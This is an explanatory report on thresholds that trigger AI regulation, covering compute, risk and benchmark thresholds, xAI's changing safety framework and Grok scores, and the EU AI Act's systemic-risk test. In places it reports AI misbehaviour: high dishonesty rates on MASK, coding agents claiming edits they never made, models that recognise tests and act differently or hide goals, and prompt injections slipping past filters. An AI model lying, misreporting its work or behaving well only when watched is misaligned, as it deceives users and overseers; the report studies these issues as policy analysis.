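# Real-world capability thresholds and benchmark scores as triggers for AI regulation

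## What a regulatory trigger is and two ways to write one

A regulatory trigger is the condition in a law, treaty or company policy that brings a duty into force. Most regulation has one. For example, American businesses with annual revenue under $500,000 are exempt from certain record-keeping duties under the Fair Labor Standards Act, and the Federal Reserve more closely supervises banks with assets of $250 billion or more. Both examples come from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study for the state's governor. The report defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it.

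Rules on AI need triggers because the duties are costly and most AI systems do not warrant them. A spam filter, for example, does not need to be tested for whether it could help someone make nerve agents. The rules usually target frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable in existence. Triggers for these models appear in laws and in safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies commit to extra precautions once a model reaches some level of ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found thresholds of this sort in nine of twelve published company policies, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Laws in the European Union and California increasingly require companies to have such frameworks.

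### One duty, written twice

Suppose a legislature wants developers to protect a model against theft and block dangerous questions about biology before releasing it, but only if the model could help someone start an epidemic. The clause that triggers this duty could read, "This duty applies to any model that meaningfully helps a novice make a biological weapon." This is an *outcome threshold*, a trigger that describes a capability by its effect in the world. The clause could instead read, "This duty applies to any model that scores above X on test Y." This is a *score threshold*, a number on a named test.

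Real texts use language close to the outcome wording. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets one threshold in its framework at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the passage, which gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background.

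Applying such a clause requires comparing what people can do with and without the model, because novices can already learn some dangerous biology from web searches and libraries. The *baseline* is what people can do with the tools they would have without the model, and *uplift* is how much better they do with it. If novices with web search complete two steps of a ten-step laboratory procedure on average, and novices who also have the model complete four, the baseline is two steps and the uplift is two more. The direct way to measure uplift is an *uplift trial*, an experiment that randomly assigns people to work with or without the model and compares their results.

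The choice of baseline can decide whether a model meets the trigger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that nobody has settled whether the baseline should include existing AI systems, or whether those should include a company's own earlier models. If they do, each model in a series could add too little help to count as "meaningful" while the series as a whole adds a great deal. The paper also argues for expressing increases in risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

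A score threshold needs no human volunteers. It uses a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. The score is a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for the thing lawmakers want to prevent, much as a written driving test is a substitute for observing safe driving. A proxy can stop tracking what it represents. *Saturation* occurs when top models score so high that a test no longer separates them. For example, if every new model scores between 96% and 98%, a threshold of 90% covers all of them and does not show which is the most dangerous. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which can allow the model to score 90% on problems it could not otherwise solve.

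Even when a test is new and secret, a model's score depends on how the test is run. The *harness* is the software, tools, prompts and computing budget that testers use to run a model. A model might score 40% with one attempt and no tools, and 65% with web search and ten attempts. If a trigger is set at 50%, the same model could fall above or below it unless the clause also specifies the harness. Outsiders usually learn about scores, and sometimes about the harness, from the *system card*, the developer's published report on a model's test results and safeguards.

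### The gap between the harm and the measurement

Thresholds tend to favour what people can count. Bommasani and colleagues accept that every threshold has this defect, because most risks vary continuously while a threshold draws a line, and because the underlying risk often can't be fully measured. They ask policymakers to find a workable compromise between the concept that justifies scrutiny and a quantity that is measurable in practice.

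The gap is worse in some fields than in others. One of their comparisons is the American limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products, which a laboratory can check by measuring the lead itself. A virology exam measures a model's knowledge, but whether that knowledge results in a weapon also depends on the user's skill, access to materials and whether anyone is willing to try.

Bommasani and colleagues sort possible triggers for AI regulation by what they measure: the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of building the model, the model's performance, or its impact after release (such as its number of commercial users). By default, they advise matching the measure to the law's purpose. A law against misuse of a particular ability should use test results for that ability, and a law about disruption from widespread use should use a measure of how widely people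 use the model.

Timing complicates the advice. A developer can estimate the cost of training in advance, but can test the finished model only after training and count its users only after release. It is therefore hard to make a duty to screen training data depend on a test result.

Bommasani and colleagues warn that triggers based on ordinary measures of company size would miss small firms with powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek, and would cover large firms from other industries that are merely trying out AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) nevertheless argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that statutes should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses.

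### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers have most often based triggers on training compute rather than on outcomes or scores. A *compute threshold* applies a rule to models trained with more than a set number of calculations, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required reports on models above 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25.

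Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, reaching 10^26 would take some 10,000 chips a full year. They favor compute as a measure partly because more compute has tended to yield more capable models, and partly because it is convenient. Developers can calculate the figure at little expense and estimate it before training starts, and the companies that rent out computing power can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will also generally get a weaker model, which partly defeats the purpose of evading it. And because compute costs money, universities and small firms fall below the threshold.

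But compute is only weakly linked to danger. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, calls compute a proxy for capabilities, which are in turn a proxy for risk. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the same institute, cites an estimate that improvements in language-model algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using a sixteenth of the compute, about 6 × 10^24, and fall below both the European and American thresholds.

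Compute spent after the main training run makes training compute an even less reliable proxy for capability. Some later refinements improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a standard example of a proxy failing, because early rules were based on "pre-training", the initial run on large bodies of text, and reinforcement learning and the compute used when a model answers a question later became more important.

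Small specialised models can be dangerous too. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to generate toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. The 2023 order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, in an attempt to cover such tools.

Supporters concede much of this. Heim and Koessler want to use compute only as an initial filter, which alerts the regulator to a model and obliges the company to examine it, with closer tests of capability determining what safeguards it needs. They also admit that it is unclear whether to raise or lower the threshold, since better algorithms are a reason to lower it and evidence that models above it are harmless is a reason to raise it. A commentary in Transformer, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, defends raising the threshold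 in this way. It argues that if regulators look closely at each new scale of model, and raise the threshold when they find nothing dangerous, they have a chance of catching a risk before it does harm.

### Risk thresholds

At the other end of the chain, a *risk threshold* limits harm itself. It sets how likely and how severe a harm may be before the activity must stop or become safer. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a member of the public's risk of death to exceed one in 10,000 per plant-year.

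Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than the alternatives because they concern the harms society wants to avoid. A capability threshold, their term for any trigger based on what a model can do, may single out an ability that turns out to be harmless. Capability thresholds may also be unintentionally stricter for biology than for hacking, whereas risk thresholds can measure both dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths or economic damage. And a company that has set its risk limit in advance will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

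The risk from frontier AI is hard to estimate because there have been few incidents to learn from, whereas aviation has long records of failures. The information needed is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on how many people would misuse the models and how able those people are. A company that may proceed only if its estimate is low has a reason to produce a low one, and the uncertainty makes this easier. Somebody must also decide how much risk to accept in return for the benefits, which is a question of values.

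For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. A company or regulator would set a risk threshold, map how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. That level would become the capability threshold, and they would base day-to-day decisions mainly on it.

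Invented figures show how the steps connect. Suppose the limit is 0.001 additional successful biological attacks a year, or one every thousand years. Suppose also that 20 novice groups a year would attempt an attack with the model's help, each with a baseline chance of success of 1 in 10,000. The model may then add at most 0.001 ÷ 20, or 0.5 in 10,000, to each group's chance. The capability threshold would be the point at which the model raises a group's chance of success by half. If there are actually 200 groups, the permissible rise shrinks to a twentieth of the baseline chance. A tenfold error in the number of would-be attackers therefore moves the threshold tenfold, and no test of the model can correct that error. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them until estimates improve.

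The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reported in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability thresholds had become the most common kind in company frameworks, and described them as a compromise between compute thresholds and risk thresholds. The term covers both "meaningfully helps a novice" and "scores above X", which work very differently when lawyers apply them.

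### Rules and standards

Lawyers would call one of those clauses a rule and the other a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when a legal command receives its content. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court or an official decides what a standard requires afterwards, when applying it to what someone has done. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a ban on dangerous driving is a standard. In Kaplow's analysis, rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later. People are also more likely to comply with a rule when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

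"Scores above X on test Y" is a rule, provided the clause also fixes the test version and the harness. If the clause leaves the harness to the tester's judgement, part of its content is decided after it is written. "Meaningfully helps a novice" is a standard, because somebody must decide after the event how much help is meaningful and who counts as a novice. Kaplow separates when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is, so a score threshold with forty pages of test protocol is still a rule.

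A compute threshold is also a rule, although people dispute which calculations to count. Risk thresholds are harder to classify. The number is fixed in advance, but estimating the risk takes so much judgement that an official applying the threshold may have as much discretion as under a standard.

Drafters can make an outcome threshold more like a rule by adding figures, such as a minimum gain in a specified uplift trial. Few companies' thresholds include such figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* faults Anthropic's thresholds because only one, about the automation of AI research, had a reasonably precise quantitative definition, and Anthropic had not indicated how it would measure even that quantity.

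A statute can also describe a dangerous capability in general terms and leave the specific criteria to an agency, because an agency can revise criteria more easily than a legislature can amend a law. The 2023 executive order worked this way. Its broad definition covered models capable of "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to weapons of mass destruction, and its compute figure applied until the Department of Commerce wrote technical conditions.

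In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) describe a spectrum from broad principles to specific rules, and they expect the best position on it to change. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting with broad principles under close oversight and adding detailed rules as knowledge grows. This advice assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at prescribing them, and the paper acknowledges that someone who rejects such assumptions might prefer more rules from the outset.

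### Three questions for any trigger

Both kinds of trigger can lose their original meaning over time. A score threshold can remain in law after models have saturated the benchmark and the score no longer distinguishes between them. An outcome threshold has no number to become outdated, but its baseline changes as ordinary tools improve, and the meaning of "meaningful" may change too. Some laws provide for revision, and the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, has urged Congress to have a federal AI standards centre develop a definition of frontier models that changes with their capabilities.

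*Who could verify it?* The developer always has the best access to its own model. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI policy in New York to warn that when regulated companies alone determine whether a law covers them, many may conclude that it does not. Outsiders can repeat a benchmark if they have the questions, the harness and access to the model. To repeat an uplift trial, they also need volunteers, laboratory space and time.

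A company may think a regulator has wrongly placed its model above the trigger's threshold, and a foreign government may doubt a company's assurance that a model is below it. If the trigger is a benchmark score, they can argue about the result of a rerun, contamination, or whether the harness drew out the model's full ability. Disputes over a real-world outcome can be about the choice of baseline, the skill of the volunteers, or the meaning of a word, in which case the parties need someone whose interpretation they will both accept.

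## xAI's thresholds on named tests, 2025 to 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok models, included example score thresholds in a draft safety framework in February 2025. By June 2026, its framework contained no scores. The company's model cards (its usual name for system cards) from this period give results on many of the same tests, so readers can compare the thresholds with the models' scores.

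### Six example limits

The draft dealt with two dangers, malicious use of a model and loss of human control over it. For malicious use, xAI listed six tests, each with an example limit and a reference score.

| Test | Task | Example limit | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Practical questions about virology laboratory work | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists; 35.4% for the best models in January 2025 |
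| WMDP-Bio | Multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous biology knowledge | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
| ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench | Multiple-choice questions on repairing altered laboratory protocols | 50% | 79% for human experts |
| BioLP-bench | Finding the mistake in an altered protocol | 20% | 38.4% for the average expert |
| Cybench | 40 professional-level hacking challenges | 30% | 35% for the leading model in 2024, with ten attempts |
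| WMDP-Cyber | Multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous hacking knowledge | 50% | 55.3% for GPT-4 |

None of these limits was binding. xAI wrote each one as "X%", gave a figure as an example, and planned to choose the tests and set the numbers later. The draft also covered only future models "not currently in development". It did not apply to Grok 4, which began training in about September 2024, according to a data disclosure xAI published in December 2025.

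xAI had promised a revised version within three months, but took six. In the meantime it released Grok 4. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted in July that the model had no system card, which other leading developers treat as standard. xAI published one on 20 August.

Even a final version of the limits would have had an exception. xAI said the benefits of releasing a model might outweigh the risk measured by a particular benchmark, for example if a model with dangerous hacking skills helped defenders more than attackers.

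### Scores with the safeguards on

Four of the six tests have a reference score from an AI model, and all four scores are above xAI's example limits. If the limits had applied to what a model could do without safeguards, existing models would have exceeded them the day xAI published the draft.

The thresholds make more sense as a test of safeguards. xAI wrote that it would consider its safeguards adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within the thresholds. Those safeguards included training the model to refuse harmful requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. Refusals lower the score because a refused question earns no marks.

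Suppose a model knows the answers to 90% of the WMDP-Bio questions and refuses 30% of them, whether it knows the answer or not. It scores 63% and passes, although it knows more of the material than GPT-4 did. A user who gets around the refusals, or a thief who copies the model and removes its safeguards, has access to the full 90%. A pass is therefore evidence about how the product responds to plain questions, but not evidence that the model lacks the capability.

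Limits of this kind would also have penalised useful answers. ProtocolQA is about ordinary laboratory work, and xAI later described the practical questions in LAB-Bench as free of weapons content. A model that matched the human experts' score of 79% would have had to refuse more than a third of the questions to lower its score to 50%.

The model cards do not show whether Grok would have met the draft limits. For the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and the next few cards, xAI removed the safeguards before testing for dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. This is the right way to measure capability, but the draft limits called for testing with the safeguards in place.

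Two 2026 model cards from SpaceXAI, a trading name xAI adopted that year, are hard to reconcile on whether safeguards were active during WMDP-Bio testing. The *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 gives a score of 90.9% and describes it as measured under the release safeguards. The *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6, published a month later, repeats that score in a chapter whose tests ran without production safeguards unless otherwise stated.

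### Two limits, then none

In August 2025 xAI (2025) replaced the draft with a framework in force. It still named VCT, WMDP, BioLP-bench and Cybench as tests it used, but set no limit on any of them. Two numerical conditions for deploying a model remained:

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions, which xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.
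- The model must give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a public test of honesty.

The draft had suggested the same 50% limit for MASK, along with four limits on measures of a model's values, such as whether the model preferred outcomes that gave it power. xAI dropped those four limits. The company planned to add thresholds on other benchmarks later.

The limit on restricted queries suits a safeguard better than an exam score does, because it is based on harmful answers themselves. But xAI did not specify whether the queries would be plain or disguised. *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that xAI's input filter missed 3% of plain requests for restricted biology and 20% of those that included a prompt injection, which is text written to hijack the system. For chemistry, the figures were 0% and 12%. The model may refuse a request that the filter misses, so these figures are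 not answer rates. Even so, the type of query could matter to whether xAI meets a limit of 1 in 20, since the filter's miss rate for biology rose from below that level to four times the limit when prompt injections were added.

Outsiders can't rerun this test because the questions are internal, and xAI's own testing was not always reliable. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI disclosed that its earlier results on a separate refusal test, which it had described as covering six languages, came from English prompts alone.

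xAI (2025) repeated both limits in December, along with the plan to add more. The new version adopted California's legal definition of catastrophic risk, and it kept the idea that a release's benefits might outweigh a benchmark's warning.

The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 names no test and sets no numerical limit. xAI (2026) commits to releasing a model only if its risks are "acceptable", and mentions "risk tiers" for each kind of danger without listing them. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were. Some of the terms come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI does not explain in the document why it removed the numbers.

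In Kaplow's terms, xAI replaced two rules with a standard, and the company decides what the standard means each time it releases a model. The June version includes some language about outcomes, such as the statement that frontier models can already give "meaningful uplift" in planning and carrying out cyberattacks. But xAI does not present this as a threshold, and no new duty follows from it.

Using judgement is reasonable because a single score can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, but SpaceXAI still refers to thresholds when it reports results. In the Grok 4.6 card, it states that the model is below the safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge that it says the June framework defines. Nobody outside the company can check this, because the published framework contains no such figures. SpaceXAI adds that the scores indicate "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained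 actor". This statement doesn't cover novices, who are the usual concern of outcome thresholds for biology.

### MASK and the 50% line

xAI's version of MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) had 1,000 questions. Testers ask the model a question in a situation that rewards lying, ask about the same fact neutrally to learn what the model believes, and compare the answers. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant for the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

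The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Refusals and evasive answers do not count as lies, so a model with a rate of 49% was not necessarily honest on the other 51% of questions.

| Model | Date of card | Test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | MASK | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | MASK | 71.9% |
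| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | MASK | 47% with reasoning, 63% without |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | MASK | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | Modified MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

xAI exceeded its own limit within a week. The framework is dated 20 August 2025, and xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), with its rate of 71.9%, is dated 26 August. xAI argued in the card that the result was not a serious concern, because the model was for coding and few people would use it as a general assistant. It also pointed out that the model had weaker dual-use capabilities than Grok 4. But the sentence in the framework that sets the limit makes no exception for coding models or weaker ones.

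Grok 4 Fast exceeded the threshold only when run without reasoning. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) also reports the effect of adding a short instruction to answer truthfully and to remind the user of the truth if asked for something false. The instruction cut the rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning, and from 63% to 54% without. The same model's score therefore ranged from 21% to 63%, depending on whether it used reasoning and whether it was given the instruction. xAI did not include the instruction in the prompt it deployed, but recommended it to developers who particularly needed truthful answers.

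After Grok 4.1 came within a percentage point of the limit, xAI changed the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 27% on "a modified version" of MASK but does not describe the modification. xAI concluded that the model was much more honest than Grok 4, which it listed at 43%. Grok 4 had received the same figure on the original MASK eight months earlier, so the comparison may be between two different tests. The December framework was still in force, and its limit referred simply to MASK.

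SpaceXAI tested Grok 4.5 on MASK-Rectified, which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This correction is reasonable, as the zoo example suggests. But the card gives no score on the original test, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall to 0.67% came from a more honest model and how much from more lenient grading.

SpaceXAI also described the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", which was consistent with the new framework. The rate nearly tripled in the next model, to a corrected 1.90%, but was still far below a 50% limit. SpaceXAI made the correction five days after the card's original date.

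### Does MASK measure anything dangerous?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, thought the limit was close to worthless even when xAI met it. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, he argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by pursuing goals its developers did not intend. MASK mostly measures whether a model will say something false when its instructions push it to, and a model with harmful goals of its own could still be honest on that test.

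A model hiding such goals would have a reason to behave well in tests and would pass. Models often recognise tests, and xAI conceded in its August framework that they may then behave differently.

Stein-Perlman also considered 50% far too high, especially since evasive answers count in the model's favour. He noted that the older Grok 2 had lied on 63% of the questions and answered honestly on only 14%. He would rather see developers audit models for hidden goals, or use controls that work even if the models are misaligned.

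xAI's case for the test was that deception may make a model harder to control. That is plausible, but it does not explain why a model that lies 49% of the time under pressure is safe to release and one that lies 51% of the time is not.

A better defence is that anyone can compare a published score with a published limit. Drew's article in The Information, *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported the Grok Code Fast 1 breach from the company's own documents. The Decoder used the Grok 4.1 model card to report that the rate had risen from 43% to 49%. Neither outlet needed access to the model or expertise in alignment. The June 2026 framework has no number to compare with a score, so nobody could report a breach of it in this way.

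This defence shows that a poor proxy can still be used to hold a company to its promise, but not that keeping the promise would make anyone safer, so Stein-Perlman's main objection remains unanswered. The check also depended on xAI running the test and publishing a bad result, and it sometimes came late. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, six days before the date on its card. A limit meant as a condition of release can't prevent a release if outsiders see the score only afterwards.

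### How long the six tests lasted

The six tests in the draft became outdated at different rates. The next table compares the reference scores with later Grok models' scores, most of which were measured without safeguards. Other companies had stronger models for much of this period, so the Grok scores understate what the best models could do.

| Test | Draft limit | Reference in the draft | Grok 4, August 2025 | Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Grok 4.6, August 2026 |
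|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 15% | 35.4% (best models) | 60% | 61% | 54% | 67.4% |
| WMDP-Bio | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) | 87% | 87% | 91% | 90.0% |
| ProtocolQA | 50% | 79% (experts) | 76% | 79% | 79% | 79.6% (open-ended version) |
| BioLP-bench | 20% | 38.4% (experts) | 47% | 37% | not reported | not reported |
| Cybench | 30% | 35% (best model) | 43% | 39% | 53% | not reported |
| WMDP-Cyber | 50% | 55.3% (GPT-4) | 79% | 84% | 91% | 90.1% |

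Six months after the draft, Grok 4 without safeguards exceeded all six limits, and its VCT score was four times the limit. If these are read as limits on capability, none of them could have been used to distinguish Grok 4 from its successors.

A limit can become useless long before the test does. A score of 67.4% on VCT still leaves room for better models to improve on it, but a limit of 15% is below the scores of the human experts and of every Grok model in the table.

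Small differences between these scores mean little. Cybench has only 40 challenges, so solving one more adds 2.5 percentage points. On VCT, the version of Grok 4 that xAI sold to developers scored 60% in August 2025, while the version on its website scored 71%. In April 2026 xAI listed Grok 4 at 55% without explaining the change. VCT includes questions with images, but the earlier cards used only its text questions. The apparent fall from Grok 4.1 to Grok 4.20 may therefore come from a different selection of questions.

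The tests also changed. SpaceXAI switched to an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, on which Grok 4.5 scored 87.0% and the newer Grok 4.6 only 79.6%. BioLP-bench no longer appeared in the cards by April 2026. That summer, SpaceXAI dropped Cybench and reported newer hacking tests such as CyberGym, on which Grok 4.6 scored 79.7%. Replacing an old test is often sensible, but a limit tied to that test can't be applied to new models if they have no scores on it.

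The text of a card can also be out of date. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI describes the model as worse than humans at CloningScenarios, a set of genetic cloning problems from LAB-Bench, but the card's own table shows the model scoring 67% and humans 60%. The description was true of Grok 4.1, which scored 46%.

### Why scores lose their meaning

WMDP-Bio has become saturated. GPT-4 had already scored 82.2%, which left little room for improvement, and Grok models since April 2026 have all scored 90% or 91%. SpaceXAI calls Grok 4.6 its most capable model, yet it scored slightly lower than Grok 4.5. The scores may accurately reflect what the models know, but a harder test is now needed to tell the models apart.

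Researchers have published the WMDP and LAB-Bench questions, and xAI trains its models on public internet data, so the training set could also be contaminated with copies of the questions. SpaceXAI chose one coding test, DeepSWE, because it was highly resistant to contamination, but the company reports no contamination check for the biology tests in the same card.

That does not show that contamination raised Grok's scores. The usual way to find out is to write new questions of equal difficulty and see whether the score drops. Grok 4.6 scored 47.8% on SpaceXAI's internal companion to VCT, about 20 points lower than on VCT itself. Contamination could explain the gap, but so could harder questions, and SpaceXAI gives no human scores on the companion test that would help distinguish the two.

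Keeping a test's questions secret protects it against contamination but prevents outsiders from repeating it. One of xAI's two limits of August 2025 used MASK, which anyone could run, including a developer who wanted to practise on it. The other used restricted queries that only xAI and those it trusted could run.

Training towards the test is a different problem because it doesn't require the actual questions. A developer can train or instruct a model to do well on that kind of question, and the improvement may not carry over to anything else. For example, xAI tried instructing Grok 4 Fast to remind users of the truth when they ask for something false, which closely fits the situations in MASK. This instruction would probably lower the dishonesty rate on new MASK questions too, so new questions would not reveal the problem. Testers would need to look for lying in quite different circumstances,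 such as when an agent reports on work it has not done.

SpaceXAI does test whether a coding agent claims to have made edits or run commands that it never did. Grok 4.5 scored 84% on this test, where a higher score means fewer false claims. The same model's dishonesty rate on MASK-Rectified was under 1%. The two scores are on different scales, but a regulator who saw only the MASK-Rectified result would know little about how far to trust the model's account of its own work.

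## The EU's test for models with systemic risk

xAI could delete its score thresholds because it had written them itself. In the European Union, the trigger for the strictest duties on AI models is in a statute, and companies cannot rewrite it. The AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, and has a special class for those "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that places such a model on the EU market must evaluate it, reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

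### How a model enters the class

Under Article 51, in the version consolidated to 27 July 2026, a model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", assessed with technical tools that include benchmarks. It is also classed this way if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make this decision, called a designation, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

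Under the first route, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, describes this figure as an initial threshold and compute as one of several approximations of capability. The count includes compute used for pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by moving compute from pre-training to the other two. It does not include the compute a finished model uses to answer questions.

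Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the notification that its model is an exception, but the duties apply unless and until the Commission informs the provider that it accepts the argument.

The provider has to supply the evidence to rebut the presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that good safeguards are not enough. By contrast, a dangerous model could meet xAI's draft limits by refusing questions. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results, so scores already serve as evidence in EU law, although no particular score triggers a duty.

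Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, lists the criteria for designation. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, benchmarks, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. The annex gives no weights for combining these criteria. A provider can request a reassessment six months after designation, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

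Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. It could therefore write a benchmark index into law without putting the Act through the full legislative process again.

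### A standard that moves with the frontier

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This test compares a model with its rivals and has no fixed score. It is not an outcome threshold, because it does not describe any effect in the world. In Kaplow's terms it is a standard, and the legislators attached a rule about compute to it.

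A relative standard can't become outdated in the way that xAI's 15% limit on virology questions did. But a model can drop out of the class without changing, because other companies release better ones. A model that could help a novice grow a dangerous virus in January can still do so in December, even if it is no longer among the most advanced. Conversely, if every model on the market were harmless, the best of them would still meet the definition.

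The phrase "most advanced models" is also vague. It could mean the best three models, or every model within a year of the best. Technology's Legal Edge calls the criteria for rebutting the presumption qualitative and discretionary, and says the Commission left the phrase broad because it expects the meaning to change.

The compute threshold, however, stays fixed until the Commission changes it. As training runs grow, a developer can exceed 10^25 FLOP with a model much less capable than the best models. The Act still presumes that this model is among the most advanced, and its provider has to prove otherwise.

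### An index made from four tests

A direct measure of capability could reduce this mismatch. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) developed one for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. The proposal is their own and does not bind the Commission.

They start by choosing tests of general ability. A suitable test is widely accepted, adds a skill that the others do not cover, and is not saturated. It should also be public if providers are to test their own models, and should cost no more than about $1,000 or three days of one person's work. They illustrated the method with four tests:

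| Test | Content | Multiplier in the index | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic questions with ten answer options | 2.60 | 73.5% |
| GPQA-diamond | Science questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes | 3.27 | 43.9% |
| MATH level 5 | The hardest of five levels of mathematics problems | 2.30 | 47.6% |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 1.98 | 90.2% |

The multipliers come from principal components analysis, a statistical method for summarising many measurements with a few numbers. Hobbhahn and colleagues took 33 models' scores on the four tests, subtracted each test's average and divided by its spread, so that a test with widely scattered results would not dominate. They then weighted and added each model's four scores, with the weights chosen so that the totals differed as much as possible between models. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on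 the others, so this total can stand for general capability. It accounted for 69% of the variation in the scores.

The weights on the standardised scores are almost equal, between 23% and 26% each. The multipliers in the table adapt these weights to ordinary scores. A model's index is the sum of four products, minus 5.25. Each product is the model's score on one test, written as a decimal (80% becomes 0.80), times that test's multiplier.

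In the last step, the regulator picks a reference model that it considers to be on the border of the class and uses that model's index as the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration. Its index was 0.99, and nine of the 33 models were at or above that level.

The choice of reference model is political, and it matters more than the statistics do. By July 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference model. If the threshold had been set at o1-preview, an early version of o1 with an index of 2.79, only two models in the table would have reached it.

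A threshold also creates borderline cases. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, had an index of 0.94, just below GPT-4o's. It would have matched GPT-4o if it had scored half a percentage point higher on each test.

### How far the ranking can be trusted

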